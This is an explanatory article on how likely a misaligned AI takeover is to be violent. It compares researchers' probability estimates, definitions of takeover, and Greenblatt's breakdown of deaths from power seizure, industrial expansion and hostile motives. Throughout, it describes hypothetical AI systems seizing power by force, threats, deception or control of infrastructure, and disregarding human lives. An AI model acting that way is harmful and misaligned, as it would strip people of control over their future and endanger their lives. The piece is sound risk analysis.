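# How likely is an AI takeover to be violent? The estimates and the reasoning behind them

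## What exactly is being estimated?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems with goals of their own come to hold effectively all power over the world, in place of people. AI safety researchers have estimated how likely this is, and some have also asked whether a takeover would be violent if it happened. AI systems might kill a great many people while taking power, or they might gain it through threats, deception or trade, or because people handed over one job after another. Published answers differ a lot, partly because people use "takeover" and "violent" for different events and take their percentages of different totals.

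The systems in question are *misaligned*. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to any system that pursues unintended objectives. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that this would include a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea. Writers on takeover mean something much worse. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt has in mind AIs that go "egregiously" against their developer's intentions and that no other group of humans controls. This excludes a coup in which a general uses obedient AI systems to seize power.

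In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales summarizes the usual argument for why such a system would seek power. Developers will build goal-driven systems because being able to give an AI a goal is useful, or training will produce such systems unintentionally. Money, technology and other resources help with almost any goal, and more of them usually helps more, so a goal-driven system has a reason to acquire many of them. Nobody has yet solved the technical problem of giving an AI reliably desirable goals, so the system's goals may include no respect for humans that would restrain it.

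The claim that power helps with almost any goal is called *instrumental convergence*. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, restates it in decision theory and finds "at least an element of truth" in it, but in many situations one cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing the agent's ultimate goals. He argues that the prediction is firmer for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which are the agents relevant to takeover. Thorstad is not persuaded. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A case for takeover has to show that AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he thinks the leading arguments do not show this.

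Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 recent studies of eight properties relevant to loss of human control, including strategic deception and autonomous replication, and judged such a loss "weakly plausible" on that evidence. Their rating describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability, and covers systems available up to mid-2025. Most estimates of violence instead assume a takeover and describe what it would look like.

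### What counts as a takeover

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose estimates people often quote, defines takeover by its outcome, regardless of how it comes about. In that outcome, AI systems govern the world, and humans have failed to build systems that share their values or care a lot about helping them. He counts this as a takeover because humanity has given up control over its destiny, even if nobody dies and the resulting future isn't terrible.

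In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power. He excludes power that AIs acquire by paying or trading with humans, as long as they largely keep their side of the deals. He also excludes futures in which digital successors of humans, such as emulated minds, hold an appreciable share of the power.

Suppose societies grant AI systems legal rights. The systems work, save, invest and stand for office, and after some decades they own nearly everything and run nearly every government, without breaking a law or contract. Their goals are still strange to us. This is an AI takeover by Christiano's definition but not by Greenblatt's. A reader put a similar case to Joe Carlsmith, whose 2021 report about power-seeking AI both Bales and Thorstad draw on. He said he would call it a takeover if AIs not descended from human minds ended up with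 most of the power. But because the AIs had used neither violence nor crime, he would call it a *bad* takeover only if the future then turned out very low in value.

Bales is closer to Greenblatt and reserves "takeover" for AI systems actively seizing power. He divides what humans would lose in a takeover, their *disempowerment*, into several kinds of loss. AI systems *dominate* people when they hold illegitimate power over them. They *incapacitate* people when they undermine their capacity to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter and social ties. They *disenfranchise* humanity when humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation. One of these losses can occur without the others. For example, an AI system that grew rich and hired people could direct a great deal of human labour while leaving daily life intact or even improving it, but humans might no longer have a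 say in where civilisation was heading. *Gradual disempowerment*, a slow loss of human influence as AI systems replace people in the economy, government and culture, is mostly a worry about disenfranchisement, and it involves no single seizure of power.

Regulators tend to use the term *loss of control*, which the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists as a systemic risk. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes the definition from the International AI Safety Report: AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". This can happen actively, when systems work against human oversight, or passively, when people delegate decisions until they can no longer follow them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can also lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI disrupts human affairs badly enough. *The Loss of Control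 Playbook* (2025) reviewed existing definitions and found that they differ in several ways, with no usable consensus. The probability of loss of control is therefore a poor substitute for the probability of takeover, let alone violent takeover.

### What counts as violent

Greenblatt used the phrase "violent misaligned AI takeover" in a 2024 public question to Joshua Achiam, then head of mission alignment at OpenAI. Achiam had put the probability that everyone would be dead within ten years (by 2032) at one in a million. *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* collects his other remarks, which are less optimistic. He said only that the chance of everyone being dead within 100 years was "much less than 100%", and he thought that most discussion neglected gradual transformations of humanity, which he found moderately plausible.

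From the one-in-a-million figure alone Greenblatt could not tell what Achiam disbelieved, and he offered him four possibilities:

- AGI (artificial general intelligence, for Greenblatt an AI able to make top human experts obsolete in most non-physical tasks) will not exist by 2032.
- AGI could not take over. Much smarter systems could, but they will not exist by 2032.
- Misalignment will cause problems, but neither extinction nor a takeover.
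- A takeover is plausible but would not kill every person.

He then asked for the probability of a violent misaligned AI takeover if AGI exists by 2032. He used "misaligned" to mean AIs that "conspire against you and your countermeasures", as opposed to AIs that users can trick into misbehaving. He used "violent" to mean that "a bunch of people die or are harmed".

Greenblatt doesn't ask about extinction because he expects a successful takeover to leave some people alive, though it might well kill billions (in his later notes he estimates an expected toll of around half of everyone living). Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely could agree with him about all of that, yet a question about extinction would make them seem to disagree deeply. It would also miss the loss of human control over the future, which Greenblatt thinks is likely to be extremely bad whoever survives.

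The phrase is still imprecise, because "a bunch" sets no threshold and nothing in it specifies when people have to die. The clearest case is fighting during the seizure of power, when AI systems kill or injure people to improve their odds, for instance by starting a pandemic. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt includes in this category the victims of failed attempts and people whom AIs kill after a partial success because humans still threaten their hold on power. Coercion by threat need not kill anyone, since a government might yield to AI systems that can prove they control weapons or electricity grids. Bales would call the result domination, but whether it "harms" people in Greenblatt's sense is debatable.

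People can also die after an AI has taken power, even if the takeover itself hurt no one. The main way this could happen is *industrial expansion*, in which AI-run industry grows so fast that it boils the oceans or strips the biosphere for energy and material, killing people as a by-product. Extinction is a separate outcome in which every human dies, and Greenblatt counts it if a takeover causes it within 300 years. He also counts people as dead if an AI rewires them into someone very different without their informed consent.

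These events can occur in any combination. A war could kill a billion people and leave seven billion alive under AI rule, while a coup in which no shot is fired could lead to extinction a century later. For estimating violence, it is useful to consider only the period in which AI systems take power. A takeover is *violent* if many people die or suffer harm while AI systems seize or secure power, and *bloodless* if the systems do so against human wishes but without mass loss of life, by threat, deception or control of key infrastructure.

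It can be hard to say whether a takeover is violent. In the discussion under *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, one commenter argued only against "violent" or "unlawful" takeovers, saying that most people mean those. A second commenter imagined AIs that bribe politicians to legalise heat pollution, then cover the ocean floor with self-replicating factories and boil the sea, killing everyone except the politicians. The first called this both violent and unlawful. The second replied that legal lobbying would work as well as bribery, and that nobody calls coal companies violent for slowly melting the ice caps. Anyone who estimates the probability of a violent takeover has to decide whether to count scenarios like this one, in which people are killed without any fighting.

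### The denominator

A *conditional probability* is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. P(violence | takeover), where the bar stands for "given", is the probability that both occur, divided by the probability of the event one assumes:

P(violence | takeover) = P(violence and takeover) / P(takeover)

The definition of takeover affects the estimate because it determines how many takeovers the violent ones are divided by. In an invented example with 100 equally likely futures, AI systems seize power violently in 10, seize it without bloodshed in 10, and gain it through a lawful, gradual transfer in 30. Humans stay in charge in the other 50. Two people who agree on all of these numbers can still give different answers. Someone using Greenblatt's definition counts 20 takeovers, 10 of them violent, and answers 50%. Someone using Christiano's also counts the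 lawful transfers, which makes 10 violent takeovers out of 50, and answers 20%.

| Quantity (invented figures) | Lawful transfers left out | Lawful transfers counted |
|---|---|---|
| P(takeover) | 20% | 50% |
| P(violence given takeover) | 50% | 20% |
| P(violent takeover) | 10% | 10% |

The bottom row, P(violent takeover), is the product of the two rows above it and does not change. It is the probability that such a catastrophe happens at all. P(violence given takeover) is the probability that a takeover would be violent if one occurred, so a person can put it at 90% and still think a takeover next to impossible.

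The gap between the two conditional figures depends on the number of lawful transfers. Achiam wrote in 2023 that an AI "won't have to take what it is given freely", because there is market demand for giving it decisions with little or no human oversight. If the lawful transfers in the example rise from 30 to 60, the violent share falls from 20% to 12.5% on the wider definition but stays at 50% on the narrower one. The gap also depends on which deaths count as violence. If legal pollution kills most people in 5 of the original 30 lawful futures, and those deaths count as violence, the share on the wider definition rises from 20% to 30%. The narrower figure stays at 50%, because those futures are not takeovers on Greenblatt's definition, provided the AIs kept their bargains.

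P(violent takeover given AGI by a date) has a different divisor, the number of futures in which AGI exists by that date. Suppose AGI exists by 2032 in 60 of the 100 futures, and 9 of the 10 violent takeovers happen in those 60. The probability is then 9 out of 60, or 15%. Greenblatt's question has this form. Its deadline applies only to AGI, so the takeover may come years later and be carried out by much more capable systems. In Achiam's figure, the deadline applies to the deaths.

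Greenblatt's four possibilities can also be read as factors in a product. Leaving other causes of death aside, the probability that everyone is dead by 2032 is the chance of AGI by then, times the chance that systems able to take over arrive in time, times the chance that they do take over, times the chance that this kills everyone before the date. If each factor is one in ten, the product is one in 10,000, which is a hundred times Achiam's figure. To reach one in a million, each factor would have to be about 3%, or one of them far smaller. Someone who thinks AGI by 2032 is almost impossible can accept the one-in-a-million figure for that reason alone and still answer Greenblatt's question with 50%.

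## Which probabilities have people given?

Most published figures that bear on violence are probabilities of related events, namely that most people die, that everyone dies, or that AI systems take power at all. To estimate from these how likely a takeover is to be violent, a reader has to divide one figure by another and check that both cover the same scenarios.

### Christiano's figures

People often asked Christiano, who once led the language model alignment team at OpenAI, for the probability of a really bad outcome from AI. In 2023 he listed his answers to several versions of the question. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

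- AI takeover: 22%. Systems that humans build account for 15 points. The other 7 are for futures in which those systems don't take over but build smarter ones, and a takeover happens later.
- Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI: 20%. Takeover causes 11 points of this, and other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism, account for 9.
- Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI: 46%. This is the sum of 22 for takeover, 9 for the deaths from other causes, and 15 for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments.

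Dividing the 11% chance of an AI takeover that kills most humans by the 22% chance of any AI takeover gives a 50% chance that most humans die if AI takes over. Christiano gave a similar figure in a comment on Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*. He thought a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but "more like a 50% than a 99% chance".

Neither figure is quite a probability of violence. When readers asked what "most" meant, Christiano said more than half of all humans, which is about four billion people. A takeover that killed 500 million would be far deadlier than any war in history, but the 11% doesn't include it. It does include cases where the takeover causes those deaths after it is over, for instance when AI-run industry wrecks the climate. The chance of violence is therefore above 50% if many takeovers kill fewer than half of us, and below 50%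 if most of the deaths come after a bloodless seizure of power.

The time limits don't match either. One reader noticed that the 11% covers deaths in the first ten years after powerful AI, while the 22% has no stated deadline. If there were another 3% chance that a takeover would kill most people after those ten years, the quotient would be 14 divided by 22, or 64%. Christiano told another reader that nearly all of his takeover probability fell within the ten years, and that his views weren't precise enough to distinguish the two.

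He asked readers to treat all the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures", and wrote that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another. Only the 15% related to his day job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that. Dividing one rough number by another adds to the uncertainty. If the 22% could as easily have been 15% or 30%, and the 11% could have been 8% or 15%, the quotient could be anything from 27% to 100%. His comment about billions of deaths gives the 50% figure some support, because in it he estimates the conditional probability directly and again arrives at about 50%. But he also wrote there that he hadn't thought about the question much, since the chance of billions dead was unacceptable to him at 10%, 50% or 90%.

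Journalists reported different numbers from a podcast interview he gave the same year. Futurism's *AI Caramba* quotes him as giving a 10–20% chance of a takeover with "many" or "most" humans dead. This fits the 11% in his list, since "many or most" covers more outcomes than "most". Fortune (2023) reported an overall figure of up to 50-50 in an article about AI taking control of humanity and perhaps annihilating it. The nearest number in his list is 46%, and 26 of those 46 percentage points are for outcomes in which most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI arrives.

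All of these estimates assume that people will try to prevent a takeover. If nobody tried, Christiano would raise his estimate of a takeover by human-built systems from 15% to about 50%. He didn't say whether such takeovers would kill a larger or smaller share of people.

One reader replied with rough numbers of their own. In about half of the takeovers they imagined, many humans went on to live reasonable lives, which lowered their estimate of the chance that everyone dies from 30% to 15–20%. Many of their figures were close to Christiano's, and they guessed that this mostly showed how uninformative explicit probabilities are on this subject. If so, the agreement is weak evidence that either of them is right.

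### Near-certain death, and unlikely violence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, are far more confident that people would die. They called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is AI much smarter than humans. The title's condition is that someone builds such an AI, not that the AI takes over, so a reader who finds the title too confident may doubt that the AI would take over, that a takeover would kill everyone, or both.

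In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt calls it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, and he puts the chance of extinction at around 25% if misaligned AIs take over. Christiano made a similar objection before the book came out. He thought a 50% chance of death was about as alarming as a 95% chance and a much more reasonable guess, and that insisting on near-certainty drew people who worry about AI into arguments that made them look unreasonable.

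In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI that was truly indifferent to humans would kill everyone, and he gives more than one reason that would be sufficient on its own. He acknowledges that to conclude we would all probably die, one must also believe that the AI won't care about us at all. He believes this but doesn't defend it there.

In another exchange with Christiano, Soares came closer to giving a number. Christiano had argued that an AI might care about existing humans just enough to keep them alive. Soares guessed that most of the possible ways of "caring" would leave people dead anyway. He wrote that he hadn't really tried to quantify his confidence and wasn't sure whether he would go above 90%. By the end of the exchange, he had moved somewhat towards the idea that such an AI would keep people around and warp them in some direction it preferred. So Soares was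 less certain about this step than the title of the book he co-wrote suggests, though the exchange took place before the book appeared.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as death. Soares counts people as dead if industry destroys their bodies and an AI stores copies of their brains, even if somebody later runs the copies. He also doesn't think humanity has survived if the AI replaces it with an "optimized" facsimile. Someone who counts some of these outcomes as survival could expect exactly the same events as Soares and still give a lower probability of death.

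Soares also didn't think the answer mattered much next to the loss of the wider universe, which he expects whether or not a few humans survive. A commenter replied that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter argued that if near-certain death is false, claiming it would frighten people into a worry they might not otherwise share. Soares answered that he wasn't misleading anyone, and that most people would change their priorities if they thought about it longer.

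Matthew Barnett, who argues for accelerating AI development, is at the other end. In 2025 he wrote that violent disempowerment was not impossible, "just unlikely". By violent he means that AIs take power by force, rather than humans willingly transferring it through legal and economic processes. He gave no percentage, and his remark is about the overall chance of a violent takeover, so it can't be compared directly with Christiano's 50%, which assumes a takeover. Christiano's overall figure for a takeover that kills most people is 11%, which many would also call unlikely. The two differ more clearly about a peaceful transfer. Barnett thinks it would probably be good or at least morally neutral, whereas Christiano's definition of takeover can include it, and he counts his whole 22% chance of takeover towards the 46%.

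### The poll of December 2025

People who discuss AI risk often give a *p(doom)*, their probability of a catastrophic outcome from AI. They don't agree on what counts as a catastrophe, so it is hard to infer much about violence from the number alone. According to one listener, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave a p(doom) of about 12% on a podcast and a probability of at least 9% for human extinction by 2050. Together these imply that extinction by 2050 is at least 75% likely if doom happens. The listener thought this was much too high. Their own numbers were 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050, which make extinction by that date about 17% likely if doom happens.

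*Quick polls on AGI doom*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum at the end of December 2025, asked separately for the probability, given AGI, of a catastrophe with mass loss of life and of "disempowerment without mass loss of life". The median answer to each question was 15%. Twelve people answered the first and only five to seven answered the second, so two or three more answers could have moved either median a long way. The respondents had also chosen to take part, and the forum's readers worry about AI more than most people do.

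Someone who held both median views would see a 30% chance of things going wrong in one of these two ways, with mass death in half of those cases. That half is an upper limit on the violent share of takeovers, because AGI could also cause mass deaths without taking control. The poll's author listed such a case among the scenarios, with the death of 10% of the population as an example.

The author gave a 15% chance of mass loss of life and a 60% chance of disempowerment without it. On these numbers, at most 15 out of 75 takeovers, or 20%, would involve mass death. The median respondent also gave mass loss of life 15%, but gave disempowerment without it only 15%. The low figure for disempowerment surprised the author, who found it very hard to imagine a vastly superior intelligence taking direction from biological humans in the long run. The two medians leave a 70% chance that AGI causes neither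 outcome, and the author asked respondents how they thought that situation could remain stable.

The poll also asked people to mark the mildest scenario they would still call doom. About 80% of the 21 who answered did not count disempowerment as doom, so the median p(doom) was 15%, the same as for mass loss of life. But human welfare "increases rapidly" in both of the bloodless takeovers on the list, which differ mainly in how heavily the AI polices people. Respondents who did not call these takeovers doom might have answered differently about a bloodless takeover that left people poor or confined.

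One critic objected to the middle of the list, where AGI takes power or ruins the Earth but spares some or all of humanity. The critic thought such futures aren't stable, because people who are powerless, worthless and in the way of those in power "just end up dead". The poll's instructions told people to count gradual disempowerment followed by extinction as extinction, so anyone who agrees with the critic would put nearly all of their probability on extinction, even if they expected AI systems to take power without hurting anyone.

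The table puts these answers side by side with the condition attached to each.

| Source | Event | Assuming | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 list | More than half of humans die because of the takeover | AI takeover | 50% (11% / 22%) |
| Christiano, forum comment | Billions die | AI takeover | About 50% |
| Greenblatt, Redwood Research | Every human dies | Takeover by misaligned AIs | About 25% |
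| Soares, forum exchange | People end up dead even if the AI "cares" in some way | Misaligned AI holds power | High; unsure whether above 90% |
| Barnett, 2025 | AIs take power by force | Nothing | "Unlikely" |
| *Quick polls on AGI doom*, median | Mass loss of life | AGI | 15% |
| *Quick polls on AGI doom*, median | Disempowerment without mass loss of life | AGI | 15% |
| The poll's author | Mass loss of life; disempowerment without it | AGI | 15%; 60% |

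### Surveys of researchers

Larger groups have estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, but seldom the form it would take. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey from 2012–2014 in which people in speculative fields, such as the philosophy of AI, gave about a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe, and technical AI researchers gave about 7%. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, so these figures combine the chance of a massacre with that of a peaceful but permanent loss of control.

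Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) tried to break up the total. In August 2020 they sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers, mostly at leading organisations in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They report the results in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. Respondents had to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and then say how likely each of five scenarios was to be the cause:

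- A single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, and the future contains very little of what we value. The survey called this "Superintelligence", after Nick Bostrom's book.
- Several AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough. Humans go extinct or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
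- Humans fight a war that AI has made worse.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

The median probability for each scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for a catch-all "other scenarios" option was 20%. Respondents disagreed a lot despite the similar medians. Nearly two thirds gave at least three of the scenarios 10% or less, while every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die).

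The first three scenarios involve misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave them 50% in total. Separating the hostile takeovers from the slow drift towards easy-to-measure goals doesn't give the violent share of that 50%, because the hostile takeovers, as described, could also be non-violent. A single AI could dominate the world by threats alone, and the scenario with several influence-seeking systems covers both extinction and a loss of influence that everyone survives. Only the war scenario is certainly violent, but in it humans do the killing and no AI has to take over.

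Clarke and colleagues advised readers to take even their main findings cautiously. Their definition of an AI catastrophe covered any catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this includes a nuclear war in a world without AGI, if a well-aligned AGI would have prevented it. The authors confirmed that they meant to include such cases, and one respondent remembered being unsure whether to count them. The survey is best read as a record of what specialists thought in 2020, because the answers date from more than two years before ChatGPT and 69% of respondents said they had already lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since entering the field.

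The best-known large survey, in which the research group AI Impacts questioned thousands of AI researchers, doesn't measure how likely a takeover is to be violent either. *Quick polls on AGI doom* notes that it did not separate disempowerment from extinction. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that the survey emphasised speculation about human extinction without specifying a mechanism. Katja Grace, who led the research, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. A survey can find that out without asking how people would die, but an estimate of violence depends on the mechanism. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which reports another survey of AI experts,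 notes that earlier work also lacked data on which scenarios experts find most plausible.

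## How is such an estimate built up?

Greenblatt's estimate does specify how people would die. In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, he supposes that misaligned AIs have taken over and considers three causes of death:

- Killing people helps the AIs to seize power or hold on to it.
- AI-run industry makes the Earth uninhabitable as it expands.
- The AIs actively want to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing them.

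He puts numbers on each cause and combines them to get about 50% expected deaths and a 25% chance of extinction. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and doesn't think people's plans should depend much on whether the answer is 25% or 90%. But he shows most of his inputs, so a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and see how much the results change.

### Industrial expansion

Greenblatt thinks that AIs with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would end up killing everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But keeping people alive would take very little of the AIs' resources. In a reply to a reader, he described how they might do it. They would build at full speed until they could make shelters, move everyone in, and then finish expanding. This would probably delay them by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. During any delay, some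 distant galaxies move out of reach, but Greenblatt puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually have. Sparing the Earth too would take more, though probably still less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them as software, known as *uploading*, might take a trillionth.

AIs that cared about people only slightly might therefore spare them. AIs that didn't care at all might do the same if someone else, such as aliens they met later, offered them something in return. Greenblatt also includes *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can never communicate each work out what the other wants and provide it, expecting the other to do the same. For instance, people in a parallel universe who had built AI safely might devote some of their resources to the goals of AIs elsewhere, expecting those AIs to spare the humans in their power.

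He puts the chance of at least slight motivation, from any of these sources, at 85%. He then sees about a 20% chance that slight motivation isn't enough. The AIs might be so impatient that even a month's delay seems expensive. Several of them might be racing each other, so that any one that stopped to build shelters would lose a large part of its share. Or they might never get round to it, much as people and companies rarely act on their very smallest priorities. The chance that the motivation exists and is sufficient is

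0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

which Greenblatt rounds to 70%. He also gives a 30% chance that the AIs care far more, by over one part in a thousand, which would probably overcome these obstacles. That lowers the 20% to perhaps 15% and raises the product to 72%. Some AIs may also not want to expand quickly. This leaves about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people, and 15 of those 25 points are for extinction.

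On average, he expects expansion to kill around 30% of people. Extinction accounts for 15 percentage points of this. About seven more come from futures in which most but not all people die, and about seven from the remaining futures, in which a smaller share dies.

### The other two causes and the sum

An AI might want to kill people. Its training data is full of them, so its goals could end up involving humans in some form that no human would choose. Someone might also pay it to harm people as a threat. Greenblatt thinks both are unlikely. An AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of living humans, and he sees little reason for anyone to care about hurting a powerless group. He gives an 8% chance that such motives cause many deaths, including a 4% chance of extinction.

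He is least sure how many people the takeover itself would kill, and says it could be most people or almost no one. He thinks a higher toll is more likely if the AIs are weak, or if many AIs go rogue, because at least one of them might then gain from mass killing. But an AI that spares people may keep some human allies while it still needs them. If expansion doesn't cause extinction, he guesses that the takeover kills 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.

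| Cause of death, given takeover | Chance of mass death | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | About 30% |
| Active wish to kill | 8% | 4% | Not given; about 7% by arithmetic |
| Seizing and holding power | Not given | 5% | 25% |
| All causes | Not given | About 25% | About 50% |

The 7% assumes that active motives kill three quarters of people in the cases that stop short of extinction.

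Greenblatt gets his total by taking a 25% chance of extinction and assuming that about 35% of people die in the other 75% of cases:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

He doesn't show how he reached the 25% and the 35%, but the inputs do lead there. The three chances of extinction add up to 24%. For the expected deaths, one can multiply the shares of people who survive each cause, treating the causes as independent. On average 70% survive expansion, 75% survive the takeover and 93% survive any active wish to kill them:

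0.70 × 0.75 × 0.93 ≈ 0.49

So 49% of people survive and 51% die.

Only the takeover component concerns conflict. If no takeover killed anyone, the 0.75 in this product would become 1, and 35% of people would still die. So about two thirds of the deaths Greenblatt expects could happen even if AIs took power without hurting anyone.

Greenblatt's 25% for the takeover itself is the average share of people killed, not the probability of violence. The average would be 25% if every takeover killed a quarter of humanity, in which case all takeovers would be violent. It would also be about 25% if one takeover in four killed nearly everybody and the other three killed nobody. No takeover can kill more than 100% of people, so at least a quarter of takeovers must involve deaths for the average to reach 25%. The figure is therefore consistent with a chance of violence anywhere from about 25% to 100%,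 and Greenblatt's notes don't narrow that range.

### What if AIs don't care even slightly?

Many of the replies to the notes dispute the 85%. One commenter found the structure of the argument reasonable but couldn't put the chance of even slight care above 10–15%. They gave 1% to preferences from training, because an alignment effort good enough to make a superintelligence care about humans would probably have prevented the takeover. They gave another 1% to trade with humans in parallel universes and 5–10% to trade with aliens. (These add up to 7–12%, a little less than the range they started with.)

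Using the commenter's 10–15% in Greenblatt's calculation leaves slight care present and sufficient in only 8–12% of takeovers. If everyone dies whenever it is absent, as Greenblatt believes, the chance of extinction rises from 25% to roughly 86–91%, and the expected share of deaths from 50% to about 92–94%. These figures are unpublished. They combine the commenter's number with Greenblatt's other inputs but omit his adjustment for AIs that care a lot, because it assumes that 30% of AIs do, which is impossible if at most 15% care at all.

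The takeover component hardly changes. Greenblatt thinks AIs that cared slightly about people would kill almost as many during a takeover as AIs that didn't care at all, so the commenter could keep his 25% for that part. AIs that cared a lot might kill fewer people while taking power, so a reader who rules them out should raise the 25% somewhat, to at most 36%. That maximum assumes that the 30% of takeovers by such AIs would kill nobody, so the other 70% would have to average 36% to give Greenblatt's 25%. Two people can therefore differ by more than 40 points on how many would die and still expect a similar amount of fighting.

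### The case for slight care

The main evidence for slight care is that humans have it. In his exchange with Soares, Christiano argued that people would collectively devote much more than a millionth of their resources to protecting the preferences of weaker creatures, even those that could not repay them. An AI that used a trillionth of its resources for humans could give everyone now alive a long and happy life. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, so Christiano found it strange to be confident that AIs will be a million times less kind. Kindness in such small amounts uses too few resources for natural selection or training to remove it. AI developers also train their systems to imitate kind people, and expect the systems to appear kind.

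As Christiano summarises it, Yudkowsky answers that human kindness depends on a number of accidents, such as our need to trade favours, which AIs almost certainly won't share. Christiano thought a long list of accidents was instead a reason to think AIs might be kind. If ten separate things each make humans a little kinder, some other collection of things could do the same for AIs.

Soares doubted that humans are kind in the required sense. He said he might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could instead satisfy them in a way that led the fish to learn the meaning of friendship. An AI that cared about people in this way might remake them into something it liked better. Christiano replied that most people trying to help another species would try something else if they saw that it hated their help.

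Eliezer Yudkowsky has also attacked a cruder argument, that superintelligent AIs will leave the Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. If it left a gap to let daylight reach the Earth, the AI would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, on the website of their book. Eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts to stay alive, at 100 watts each. Supplying that would be trivial for an AI that could harvest stars, but they compare it to feeding the nearest anthill,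 which almost nobody does even though sugar is cheap.

Greenblatt agrees that even if keeping people alive takes few resources, the AI won't do it without some reason to. Yudkowsky and Soares think the condition is stricter, and that the AI would spend the 800 gigawatts on people only if it preferred this to every other use of that power. An AI that cared slightly about people could still prefer another use.

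A commenter on the Redwood Research notes compared this to buying fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than stocking 1% of the pantry with apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, and still give them up for the extra galaxy it could reach by not waiting. Greenblatt agreed that such a preference wouldn't save anyone, but he has in mind an AI that would spend a billionth of its resources on humans however rich it became. He thinks people are often like this, since even fairly utilitarian ones probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The commenter thought this described people well but was a poor description of generic AI agents that developers train by reinforcement, meaning by rewarding successful behaviour.

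Another participant thought it would be odd for an AI to have no niceness, but that its niceness could take other forms. The AI might have so many equally small concerns that none of them could justify the delay. Or it might consider each solar system separately and always find something it would rather do there than keep humans. The participant put the chance that AIs spare people out of niceness at 25% at most, and their own estimate was much lower.

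Greenblatt replied with new figures. He put the chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons at 35%, though he had said roughly 50% elsewhere in the discussion. He put the chance that trade would provide enough incentive at 75%, assuming the AIs take acausal trade seriously and nobody offers more for some other outcome. If the two were independent, at least one would hold in about 84% of takeovers, close to his original 85%. However, he agreed that they are correlated, which lowers the combined figure. He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35%.

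These figures make trade more important than kindness. Without trade, people would survive expansion in 28% of takeovers (a 35% chance that the AI cares about them times an 80% chance that this is enough). With Greenblatt's other inputs, the expected share of people killed would then rise from 50% to about 80%. This is the weakest step in the calculation because the result depends so heavily on trading partners that nobody has observed.

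Even if the partners exist, they might not want what humans want. The same participant suggested that some would pay for humans in a kind of zoo, or for stored copies, which an AI could later sell to the widest range of buyers. Like Soares, Greenblatt was willing to count it as death if an AI uploaded people against their considered wishes. He didn't think this changed his numbers much, because keeping bodies alive takes only slightly more resources than scanning brains, and a buyer who cared about people would probably respect their wishes.

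Some readers are more optimistic than Greenblatt. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* holds that slight concern for human welfare is enough to make current AI development likely to leave humanity powerless but not extinct. It places the remaining danger of catastrophic harm or extinction in the transitional period.

### Would killing people help?

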